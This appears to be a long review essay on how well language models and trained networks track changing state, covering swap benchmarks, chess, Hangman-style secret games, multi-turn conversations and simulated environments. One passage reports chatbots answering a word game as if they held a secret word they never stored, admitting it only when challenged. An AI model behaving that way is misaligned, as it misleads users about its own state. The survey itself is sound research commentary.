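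A better training goal doesn't make up for narrow data. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained taxi models on shortest paths, both to predict several turns ahead and to match their own later vectors. In the best version, a probe read the current intersection correctly 97 percent of the time, but the compression score rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. The original model trained on random walks had scored 0.50 with ordinary training.

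Beckmann and colleagues examined the models from the next-latent study and found that the one trained to predict its next vector lost track of its position on 0.24 percent of moves in difficult rides, compared with 0.56 percent for the same architecture with ordinary training. It also encoded the streets more accurately. But it recovered from fewer of its errors, and when the detours were the turns to which it assigned the lowest probability, it completed 78.5 percent of rides, only slightly more than the other model's 77.5 percent.

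## How accuracy changes as the number of updates grows

The taxi model lost track of its location mainly on unusually long rides, but those rides also involved situations that were rare in training. To isolate the effect of length, researchers need tasks they can lengthen without changing anything else. Two studies from November 2026 did this with swaps and other changes to variables, and they give quite different impressions of how many updates current models can track. A third study used chess, whose rules stay the same however long the game lasts.

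### One document, four kinds of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes four kinds of update, ranging from writing a value once to swapping two values. The paper's benchmark, StateBench, has documents of each kind with 8 to 64,000 updates. Ai2, the research institute that released the benchmark, illustrates the task in its announcement, *StateBench* (2026), with a mystery novel, whose readers need to know who had the knife when the murder took place.

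Every StateBench document begins as a swap document. It has 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and a long list of swaps, interrupted by between 1 and 64 lines that reset a variable to a new value. The researchers then rewrite the document line by line to produce the three easier kinds. Suppose `x` is 4, `y` is 9 and a temporary variable `tmp` is 2, and that values wrap around to 0 after 99. A swap of `x` and `y` takes three lines, which become:

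| Kind of update | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | `tmp = x` | `x = y` | `y = tmp` |
| Change based on own value | `tmp = tmp + 2` | `x = x + 5` | `y = y + 95` |
| Overwrite | `tmp = 4` | `x = 9` | `y = 4` |
| Write once | `tmp = 2` | `x = 4` | `y = 9` |

In the first three versions, `x` ends up as 9 and `y` as 4, while in the last one nothing changes. All four have the same number of variables and updates, in the same places, so any difference in accuracy comes from the kind of update.

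The researchers also measured how often an error would matter by checking, at each step, whether changing a variable's value could change the final answer. In a typical overwriting document, it could at 8 percent of steps, because a later line usually erases the altered value. In the two harder kinds, it could at about 75 percent of steps. Programs from CruxEval, a standard test of code understanding, tended to have either very few such steps or very many, so real code contains both situations.

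### Networks trained on the task

The researchers trained networks of different architectures, each with 275 million parameters, on documents with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on documents up to 250 times as long. The transformers learned the write-once and overwriting documents well at the training lengths. Beyond those lengths, the transformer without information about token positions became less accurate immediately. The one with rotary position embedding, a common way of supplying that information, stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length, or about 2,500 updates. Neither transformer fully learned the swap documents, even at the training lengths.

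Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, stayed accurate for up to 64,000 updates of the three easier kinds. On swaps, it was perfect at the training lengths. It stayed accurate up to about ten times those lengths if its updates allowed negative eigenvalues, which let its memory swap two slots, but otherwise failed as soon as documents got longer. Networks that combined transformer and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

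Theory doesn't explain all of these failures. In principle, a transformer can handle write-once documents of any length, and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can do the same for swaps, but neither learned to do so from training on short documents.

### Pretrained models on StateBench

The researchers also tested models trained on ordinary text, without special preparation for the task. These models had to choose the correct final state from five candidates. The largest were two 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family, a transformer and a hybrid with recurrent layers. Both did well on write-once documents and got about 90 percent of overwriting documents right. On swaps, every model scored at chance at every length.

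Accuracy depended heavily on how the documents were worded. StateBench presents each list of updates in six forms, including program code, people moving between rooms and instructions for filling in a spreadsheet. One form hides the updates in an essay as "special magic numbers", as in RULER, an older test of long documents. On write-once tasks, the smaller models were nearly perfect in the essay form but close to chance in the spreadsheet form. Write-once tasks don't require models to combine updates, so these errors must come from failing to find or interpret the relevant line.

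Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write out the final state instead of choosing it. All four did well on write-once and overwriting documents. On the two harder kinds, their accuracy fell to chance, which was almost zero here, as the documents grew from about 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. StateBench documents use very roughly 15 to 25 tokens per update, so the models failed somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand updates.

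Length alone can't explain this, because the same models handled equally long documents in which each update replaced the old value. They could evidently find the right line in 64,000 tokens of text, but they failed when the answer depended on a long chain of lines, each of which changed the result of earlier ones.

### Two events and two hundred

Lee measured reading and composing separately on the S5 task. Qwen3.8-27B had got only 3 of 100 two-event sequences right without reasoning, but with reasoning it could track much longer ones:

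| Events | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences right | 96 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 23 of 25 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

A sequence of 64 or more events counts as correct only if every intermediate state is correct. No run reached its output limit, so the model had room to finish.

The sequences of 8, 16 and 32 events contain 3,200 events in total, and the model made no mistake in them that affected an answer. The longer sequences contain about 3,650 events, and the model got the answer wrong in seven of those sequences. The samples are small, but this difference is larger than chance would usually produce if every event had the same risk of error. Errors seem to become more common as the reasoning trace grows, as in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues.

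At 8 to 32 events, the model generated about 230 to 250 tokens per event, although writing down the order of five items takes only a handful. At that rate, a sequence of 256 events would take around 60,000 tokens.

### A thousand room swaps

In Lee's main test, each document listed five people and their rooms, followed by 100, 300 or 1,000 numbered lines in Korean, such as "57. A and B swapped rooms". There were five documents of each length. The models had to give each person's final room without running code, and an answer counted only if all five rooms were right.

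In one setup, the model reasoned through a whole document by itself. In the other, it received 50 lines at a time and only had to list the pair named in each line. A program outside the model, called the register, then applied those swaps in order. The table shows how many of the five 1,000-swap documents each model got right.

| Model | Reasoning alone | Reading only, with register |
|---|---|---|
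| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 | 4 | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0 | 5 |

Three of the ten models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, which shows that an autoregressive model can carry a state through 1,000 updates in its own text. However, a model that solves only 60 percent of such documents would still get all five right about 8 percent of the time. One document ended in the same state it started in, so a reader who assumed that nobody had moved would get one of the five right.

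The four models that scored zero failed in different ways. Nemotron used up its 32,768 tokens on every document without giving an answer. Qwen answered with each person's starting room. Terra placed an average of 1.2 people correctly and Luna 0.8, both below the 1.4 they would have placed by assuming that nobody had moved.

For two of the successful models, Lee reports the number of reasoning tokens at each length:

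| | 100 swaps | 300 swaps | 1,000 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3,092 | 9,037 | 27,661 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,389 | 8,169 | 15,534 |

Sonnet used about 30 tokens per swap at every length, as expected if it writes a short line for each swap. GPT-6.1 Sol used 24 per swap on the shortest documents and 16 on the longest, and made no mistakes on either. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol used 11,289 tokens for 1,000 swaps, or about 11 per swap, but got one document wrong.

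The register saved time and money even when both methods gave the right answer. Sonnet's median time per 1,000-swap document fell from 136 to 10 seconds, and its average cost fell from 33 to 15 cents. Much of the speedup came from reading the 50-line chunks in parallel, since reading them one after another would have taken about 83 seconds.

A short text-matching pattern and a program that applied the swaps solved all 15 documents without a language model, taking a quarter of a millisecond on the longest. Terra, Luna, Qwen and Nemotron identified all 5,000 swaps correctly in chunks but got no document right by themselves, so an inability to understand individual lines doesn't explain their failures.

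Some of these models may have failed to find the next update rather than failed to apply a swap. Returning to a list of 1,000 lines after each update and finding the next one is harder than reading 50 lines and copying out the pairs. Rahmani's code world model made most of its errors at that step. The register removes both jobs, because the chunks arrive in order and the program always tracks the position.

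### When one misreading is enough

When the swaps are combined exactly, any remaining error must come from reading them. Two models with 4 billion parameters each, small enough to run on one graphics card, read five documents of 1,000 swaps. One misread 1 of 4,950 swaps and the other misread 2 of 5,000. Both were more than 99.9 percent accurate, but each solved only three of the five documents. Each wrong answer came from a single misread pair, and one document went unanswered because the model returned the wrong number of lines.

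For much longer sequences, Lee trained a small classifier to identify each event from the activations of a model with 0.8 billion parameters, without changing the model. The classifier identified all 43,687 events correctly in each of 299 sequences, and in 472 of 473 sequences in a later test. The same model had nearly always failed after two events when asked for the state directly. However, the classifier learned from labels for every event, which gave it far more help than a model that receives only instructions. Lee's company has not released the trained classifier.

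A system can't safely skip uncertain events. In an early trial, a version that skipped them got the final state right between 0.5 and 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent without skipping. Random guessing among the 120 possible arrangements would be right 0.8 percent of the time.

A better solution is to keep more than one possible state when a report is ambiguous. In a replay of earlier runs, the register kept several candidates whenever the classifier's top two scores were close. This caught all 24 errors, and the true state always stayed among the candidates. But nothing in the documents narrowed the candidates down again, so between 74 and 99.7 percent of positions in the long sequences no longer had a single state. The rule would also have missed another error, found later, because its score was so high.

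Updates are much harder to read when they are written in ordinary prose, and a register that calculates exactly can't correct an update that was misread. Lee tested models on comments from software projects' issue trackers, such as "moving this to the next release", which doesn't name the release. Each question depended only on the latest change to one field, so there was almost nothing to combine. Even after training on 61,666 examples, a 4-billion-parameter model identified the new value in only 68.8 percent of 500 comments, compared with 61.0 percent for guesses based on how often each value occurred.

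The register can also lower accuracy. On 150 questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 94.7 percent without the register and 86.0 percent with it. The same model failed every document with 1,000 swaps.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

StateBench suggests that leading models fail at a few hundred to a few thousand updates, but in Lee's test three models solved every document with 1,000 updates. The two tests covered only some of the same models. GPT-6 Luna failed both, while Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have passed one and failed the other.

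One likely cause is how much room the models had to reason. Lee also ran StateBench with the benchmark's prompts and public data, using each provider's default reasoning setting and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. Each row of the table covers 30 documents, which were about 32,000 tokens long for Opus and Sol and about 16,000 for Luna.

| Model and kind of update | Right alone | Cut off by the limit | Right with four times the limit and high effort | Right with register |
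|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, own value | 17 | 13 | not tested | 29 |
| Opus 5.5, swap | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, own value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swap | 0 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, own value | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swap | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29 |

Opus was right every time it finished a document where each variable changes based on its own value. It scored 17 out of 30 because it hit the output limit on the other 13, so the score is a poor measure of its ability to track state. It finished only six of the swap documents and got three of them right. Opus used about 25,000 tokens on each 1,000-swap document in the room test, so the same limit would probably have cut off its correct answers in that test too.

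Sol and Luna nearly always finished, but their answers were nearly always wrong, and a much larger output limit with more reasoning effort hardly helped, so the limit doesn't explain their results. For these two models, Lee's runs confirm the StateBench result. It is unclear how much an output limit affected the original StateBench scores, because the paper's description of its runs with commercial models mentions neither an output limit nor a reasoning setting.

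The room test is also easier in other ways. It always has five people, while StateBench has up to 16 variables plus a temporary one. A swap takes one line in the room test and three in StateBench. Some StateBench formats also put unrelated text between updates.

The numbering may matter even more. Each room swap begins with its line number, so a model that has just handled line 412 can look for line 413. Lines in StateBench have no numbers, and the same line may appear many times. Because of this problem, Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a trace can carry a state relies on a careful way of counting events. Nobody has yet run the room test without line numbers to see how much of the success depends on them.

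StateBench is easier in one respect because it resets some variables, which erases earlier mistakes about them. But each document has at most 64 resets, so this helps little when there are thousands of updates. Models that could write and run a program did far better on the same StateBench documents, getting 24 to 30 of 30 right, so they must have understood the updates.

### Chess games that no human would play

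A chess position is a richer state than a list of variables. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks on 10 million human games to give the complete position after every move. The input records only the starting and ending squares of each move, as in "d3c4", so the network has to work out which piece moved. According to Merrill and colleagues, following a game in this notation can be as hard as the S5 task.

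The position consists of 75 values. Sixty-four of them describe the squares, and the rest cover whose turn it is, castling, en passant (a special pawn capture) and two move counters. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 values are right.

Walker and Lyons tested the networks on new human games and on games in which both sides choose legal moves at random. The networks had seen every move in the random games during training, but these games quickly lead to positions that human players never reach. They are also much longer, averaging 328 moves, counting both sides' moves, compared with 69 in the human games. To separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliar positions, Walker and Lyons also cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones. The table gives the share of positions that the largest networks, with six layers each, got entirely right.

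| Network | Human games | Random games, human length | Full random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The last three are recurrent designs. All four networks are nearly perfect on human games. Memorization doesn't explain this, since the transformer still scored 99.95 percent on move sequences that don't occur in its training data. Random moves alone raise the transformer's error rate from about 1 position in 2,500 to 1 in 38. The larger drop in accuracy comes when the random games run to their full length.

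Smaller networks differed in accuracy even on human games. With one layer, the transformer got 27 percent of positions right and Mamba-3 got 52 percent. With two layers, the transformer reached 74 percent and Gated DeltaNet 99 percent. Updating the state within a single layer is a clear advantage when a network has few layers.

A six-layer transformer can follow a game of 69 moves because it doesn't need to work through every move. The piece on c4 after "d3c4" is whichever piece was on d3, which depends on the last move that ended there, and so on back to the piece's starting square. The chain has as many steps as the number of times that piece has moved. Most pieces in a human game move only a few times, but in a long random game some keep moving for hundreds of moves. This may partly explain why full random games are so much harder.

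A transformer that works backward like this needs the whole record. Consistent with this, the earlier study *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* found that transformers did significantly worse when they could not attend to the full history of the game.

### What goes wrong late in a game

Walker and Lyons also report accuracy at different stages of the full random games. For the transformer, it fell as follows:

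| Moves so far | 0–20 | 80–100 | 160–180 | 240–260 | 320–340 | 400–420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions entirely right | 99.99% | 89.75% | 79.95% | 72.82% | 37.61% | 0.04% |
| Average number of wrong values, of 75 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

By move 400 the transformer almost never gets a whole position right, but on average it has only three of the 75 values wrong. Zero accuracy on whole positions can therefore mean that a network gets nearly every value wrong or only a few.

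Some of these wrong values come from counting moves rather than tracking pieces. Over the full random games, the transformer got the whole board right 81 percent of the time and both move counters right 85 percent of the time. Gated DeltaNet scored 87 percent on the board and 66 percent on the counters. It therefore had the worst overall score, even though it tracked the pieces better than the transformer. Human games rarely reach move 200, so the networks presumably had few chances to learn what the counter should show after that.

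Mamba-3 tracked the pieces best, getting 92 percent of boards right. It got every position right in 11 percent of the full random games, compared with 5 percent for the transformer. On human games, both models did so more than 99 percent of the time, so a test that used only human games would have shown almost no difference between them.

### Language models playing blindfold

Walker and Lyons's networks only report positions, and in training they were given the right answer after every move. General-purpose language models are not trained this way. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 of these models play chess, partly in a blindfold mode where the model sees only the conversation of moves so far. They then measured how often each model proposed a legal move in the same 1,000 positions, with and without a written description of the board. The blindfold conversations averaged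 47 turns.

| Model | Legal moves, board shown | Legal moves, blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |

The first four are reasoning models, and all did worse without the board. Doubao and DeepSeek-R1 tried to rebuild the position from the moves and often failed, especially in conversations of more than 90 turns. Their illegal moves came in longer conversations than their legal ones, which is consistent with errors building up as a model replays the game.

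GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not reason at length, did no worse without the board, and conversation length made little difference. But they proposed an illegal move about a quarter of the time with or without the board, so this doesn't mean they tracked the game well. GPT-4.1 mostly seemed to continue from the last move without working out the position, while Claude seemed to reconstruct it. Lists of chess moves are also common in training text, so language models may produce a plausible next move more easily from a list than from a description of the board.

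In ChessArena, nearly every model chose a legal move at least 95 percent of the time when the prompt listed the legal moves, whether or not it was playing blindfold. A model can do this by copying a move from the list, without tracking the board. Nearly all the models had the list when they played blindfold, so most of the blindfold ratings are weak evidence about state tracking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played blindfold without the list and reached a rating of 1588. A player choosing legal moves at random was rated 1524, and the difference is within the margins of error.

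All these models are from 2025, and evidence on newer ones is thinner. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) presents four blindfold chess games that Fugu, a system from the company Sakana, played against three other leading models and a chess program of expert strength. After the opening, each message contained only the opponent's latest move. Sakana concludes that Fugu keeps track of the board over a long game, but there are only four games, and Sakana picked them to represent its own product, so they can't establish how often Fugu would lose track.

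Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, ran a larger test with Chinese chess. Twelve models each played 119 endgames three times, starting from positions in which they could force checkmate. They played either with the updated board shown after every move or with the board shown only at the start, followed by a report of each move and capture. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 22.1 percent of its games with the updated board and 14.0 percent without it. Across all the models, the share of games lost through invalid actions was 2.7 percent with the updated board and 27.6 percent without it.

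Some models evidently had trouble from the start, which suggests that the growing number of moves was not the main problem. In the games that models played without board updates and lost, rejected moves made up 29 percent of their actions in the first quarter of the game and 33 percent in the last.

The two settings also used different instructions and gave different feedback. Chai and colleagues therefore took positions that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had won before and removed only the board updates and the commands for inspecting the position. GPT-5.5 then won 38.1 percent of its games, compared with 39.7 percent with both aids and 9.5 percent in the original setting without the board. The corresponding figures for Gemini were 41.7, 48.3 and 20.0 percent. Removing the aids lowered the two models' win rates only a little, but these games were capped at 40 moves, far shorter than the sequences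 on which the networks in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* failed.

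## Conversations, hidden-information games and simulated environments

A model that reads a list of swaps or chess moves only has to track changes made by others. In a conversation or a game, it also acts, and each reply has to be consistent with what it has already said and done. Some of the facts it has to stay consistent with may not appear in the text, such as a number the user asked it to pick and keep secret.

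### A number that nobody wrote down

Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model answered "lower" to the first guess, 60, and also to 41, which left only the numbers from 1 to 40. It then answered "higher" to 70, so no number fits all three answers.

The model could have avoided this contradiction without having a number in mind. It only needed to work out the lowest and highest values still possible from the guesses and answers in the text, and give answers that left at least one number possible. The length of the conversation can't explain the mistake, because the conversation was very short and the third answer contradicted the first.

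Gemini 3 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, did choose a number. After the first guess of 60, its reasoning recorded that it had picked 42, and it correctly answered "lower". The next guess was 42, but it wrongly answered "lower" again. Mozer and colleagues report that the chosen number was still part of the model's input at that point. If so, the model failed to use a state it had written down.

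That interpretation depends on whether the software kept the model's reasoning between turns. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that chat interfaces normally discard it after each turn. Without that reasoning, the conversation would show only that the number was below 60, so "lower" would be a reasonable reply to 42. The puzzle dates from around 2020, and Mozer and colleagues note that developers may have trained other models to handle it.

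In a guessing game, a model that never writes down its secret number may not have chosen one. The network computes all its activations, including the cached ones, from the text, so they can't hold a choice that the text doesn't already determine. The model may give some number a higher probability than the others, but nothing commits it to that number, and the probabilities can change with each new guess.

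### Copies of the same game

Baldelli and colleagues turned this into a proof about games such as Hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", so the word could be "game" or "cake", and the player guesses M. The host must say yes if the word is "game" and no if it is "cake". A model that sees only the public conversation has the same text in front of it either way, so

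$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far, secret is "game"}) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far, secret is "cake"})$$

The left side should be 1 and the right side 0, so the model can't be faithful to both possible secrets.

Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such model can both keep its secret open and stay consistent with it. That is slightly too strong, because a model that used "planet" in every game, with the word in effect stored in its weights, would never contradict itself. The proof rules out only a secret that the model picks afresh for each game and never writes down.

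To test real models, they had a program play four turns and then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was one of five candidate words, all of which fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms, as it might for a medical student practicing diagnosis. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each of two models passed, out of the four tested.

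| What the model could see | GPT-OSS-120B, Hangman | Qwen3-235B, Hangman | GPT-OSS-120B, illness | Qwen3-235B, illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 12 | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| Plus Mem0, a retrieval memory | 6 | 8 | 50 | 18 |
| Plus all its earlier reasoning | 82 | 98 | 54 | 82 |
| Plus private notes, updated every turn | 98 | 100 | 96 | 56 |

Mem0 and three similar systems mostly failed because they stored pieces of the public conversation. In one game, Mem0 recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H, but it had no secret word to record. The private notes from another game contained the word "planet", the letters guessed and the number of lives left. Such notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning.

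The notes worked best when the software made the model update them every turn. Qwen3-32B passed 92 percent of Hangman games this way, but 12 percent when it could decide whether to update them. Notes also didn't help when a model revealed the secret in its public replies. Even with notes, the same Qwen model passed only 18 percent of the illness games, and it had a strong tendency to name the illness in those replies.

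Commercial chatbots had the same problem in November 2025. According to its reasoning summary, Gemini 3 chose the word "galaxy". When asked whether the word contained an A, it answered no, and its reasoning now referred to "jungle". ChatGPT and Claude also played without a stored word, and all three acknowledged this only when challenged.

The secret never changes in these games, so they test storage more than updating. A model that fails at Hangman may still be able to apply a thousand swaps correctly if it can write down the result.

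### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions from existing tests and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. Eight melt per hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The simulated user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers as soon as it knows Jay's rate and target will say 3 hours and then have to abandon that answer.

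The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. Splitting the instructions over several turns lowered performance by 39 percent on average. When models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. Performance fell even though models could make several attempts in a split conversation, which ended as soon as one was right.

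Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score. Splitting the instructions lowered the 90th-percentile score by 16 percent but more than doubled the gap between the two, to about 50 points. Models could often do the task, but their success varied from one conversation to the next. The reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

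Laban and colleagues trace this to four behaviors. Models proposed full solutions too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and relied too much on their own earlier wrong attempts. They also gave the first and last turns more weight than the middle ones, and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got lost even in short conversations where the instruction was split in two.

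Repeating the information helped only partly. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

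The most informative comparison is between the second and last rows. In both, the user's final message contains everything the model needs, but GPT-4o scores 14 points lower when an earlier conversation precedes that message. The earlier conversation itself must therefore be lowering the score. This fits the finding of Sinha and colleagues that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes.

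Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and still found an average accuracy loss of 33 percent in conversations, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The losses shrank most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. Laban suspects that losses are larger in real use because users also change their minds.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reran four of the tasks and found bigger losses, although they presented the pieces in a more logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7 percent (or 91.1, going by the individual task scores) to 48.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7 to 60.8. They attribute the losses to ambiguity. For example, when a user adds a detail without commenting on the model's last answer, the model may treat this as approval. They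 think that when a user's intent is unclear, models default to what an average user would want, and that larger models do this too.

Their remedy is a separate call to a language model, which rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request. The rewrite follows a few rules drawn from earlier failures. For example, it uses only what the user said and ignores the assistant's replies. Rewriting raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6 percent and DeepSeek's to 81.9. It also raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 73.9 percent, while retrieving facts with Mem0 raised it only to 56.5.

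By the end of this test, the user has supplied every piece of information, and the rewriting step recovers much of it from the same conversation. Liu and colleagues' argument that the missing information isn't in the conversation therefore can't fully explain the failures. A better description is that the model has all the facts but hasn't combined them into a current version of the request. The rewritten request is such a version, a compact written state that leaves out the failed attempts.

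Revising a document poses a similar problem, since each edit applies to the latest version, not the original. In another test of long conversations, Scale AI found that models seemed to have more trouble editing earlier versions of their own responses than following instructions or recalling information.

### Language models in place of the environment

A language model can also simulate the environment instead of acting in it, predicting what an agent will see after each action. To do this well over many steps, the model must keep its predictions consistent. If it reports that a file exists, the file should still be there ten commands later, even though no real computer is storing it.

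Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, tested language models as world models, or simulators, of five text environments. With enough training, the models captured how the environments changed in a coherent way, and they improved predictably with size and more data. When one of these world models checked GPT-4o's actions on WebShop, a simulated online store, GPT-4o's performance rose by 5.5 percent.

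Checking an action may require looking only one step ahead, so that gain is weak evidence about long simulations. Li and colleagues also found that the benefits depended on the environment's complexity and on how much of the possible behavior the training data covered. An agent that does something unusual can therefore reach states where the simulation's predictions are poor.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* covers seven kinds of environment, including web search, computer terminals and Android phones, and draws on more than 10 million recorded interactions. With a search engine, most of the relevant information is in the conversation, but a terminal has an internal state that commands change and the screen mostly doesn't show. In one example, the prompt describes a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. A large software package should download normally and then fail to unpack, and a later command that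 reports disk usage should show the disk as full. The model has to reflect the same event in its responses to several commands.

The simulator learned from real sessions, in which the earlier screens are always correct. When it runs a simulation, the earlier screens are its own predictions and may be wrong. Agents that practiced in its simulations still improved more than agents that trained only in real environments. An agent can evidently learn from an imperfect simulator, so we can't tell from this result how long the simulated worlds stayed consistent.

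In *WorldTUI*, Edwardsson (2026) trained a language model with 360 million parameters to act as a terminal, with no shell or file system behind it. After each keypress, the model predicts which parts of the screen change. It usually kept track of what the user had written to a file a few commands earlier, but errors built up in longer sessions, and a mistake in a filename persisted to the end.

Edwardsson therefore let the model run for a few steps, compared its screen with the real one, and trained it to repair small differences at the next keypress. The repair could only introduce words that had appeared on an earlier real screen or in the user's typing, because otherwise the training would have rewarded the model for inventing things. This training and some additional data raised the model's score on Edwardsson's own test from 24 to 38 out of 47.

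This works because the original information is still in the session's history. If the model has misspelled a filename the user typed, it can check the user's message, but it has no such source for a file it made up.

### Whether the state fails before the plan

When an agent makes an impossible move, it may have planned badly, or it may have planned well using outdated information about the world. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tried to find out whether the agent's planning or its information about the world goes wrong first. Their agent keeps a written description of the world. At each step, one model call reads the description and chooses an action, and another updates the description with what the agent then observes. A simulator records the true state, so the researchers can compare it with the description at every step.

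The study used three environments. In one, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In another, it finds its way through rooms with locked doors, keys and switches. In the third, it runs a series of software tools, each of which needs results from earlier ones. The study varied how much the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on.

In failed runs near the point where success dropped, the agent's written state usually became inaccurate before the agent took an invalid action. Song and Cai counted the state as lost when its agreement with the true state, averaged over several steps, fell below half. This happened before the first invalid action in 71 to 78 percent of the runs they analyzed, typically by two steps. In almost all the others, both happened at the same step. The table shows how much of the true state Claude Haiku 4.5 described correctly.

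| Environment | Three steps before | Two steps before | One step before | At first invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 84% | 68% | 51% | 39% |
| Locked doors | 81% | 66% | 52% | 41% |
| Software tools | 79% | 63% | 49% | 37% |

The measure averages over recent steps, so it reacts late, and the real lead may be longer than two steps. The order is consistent with a wrong state leading to bad actions, but doesn't prove it. A direct test would replace the description with a correct one just before the expected failure and check whether the next actions become valid. The table also shows that an agent can keep making valid moves while about half of its description is wrong, much as the taxi model could take a legal turn while wrong about which intersection it was at.

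Song and Cai call the failure a phase transition, by analogy with water coming to a boil. When Haiku moved objects, it always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. A simple build-up of independent errors would be much more gradual. If 100 runs all succeed, the true success rate is probably at least 97 percent. With four times as many things to track, each with the same risk as before, success should then be at least about

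$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

The actual figure was zero, so either the risk per item or some other difficulty must have grown with the number of items. The 40-step limit might have contributed if larger puzzles take more steps to solve. Song and Cai also chose this environment for their main test partly because success had dropped steeply in a pilot.

The drop came at about 14 items for Haiku, 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B. These four results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that stronger models reach the boundary later, since the drop came earlier for GPT-4o than for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. All four models are well behind current ones.

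### Looking again and taking notes

An agent that can look at the world doesn't have to rely on a long chain of updates. Suppose it updates its state correctly 99 percent of the time and sees the complete true state after every tenth update. Just before each look, its state is right with a probability of

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

and this is as true after 1,000 updates as after ten. Without looking, the agent would almost never get through 1,000 updates without a mistake. Regular observation turns one long tracking problem into a hundred short ones.

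An agent that observes only part of its environment can correct its beliefs only about that part. If it sees only the room it is in, for example, a mistaken belief about a key in another room will remain. This may be why Song and Cai's agent could lose track of the state even though it received a new observation at every step.

Notes help with facts the agent can't see again, such as a secret word or a rule it has worked out. They can also preserve a mistake, as with the outdated note that led Qwen3-8B to move locked files. Tools can replace memory altogether. An agent that lists a folder's contents doesn't need to remember which files it created, and one that runs a program to apply a series of updates doesn't need to apply them itself.

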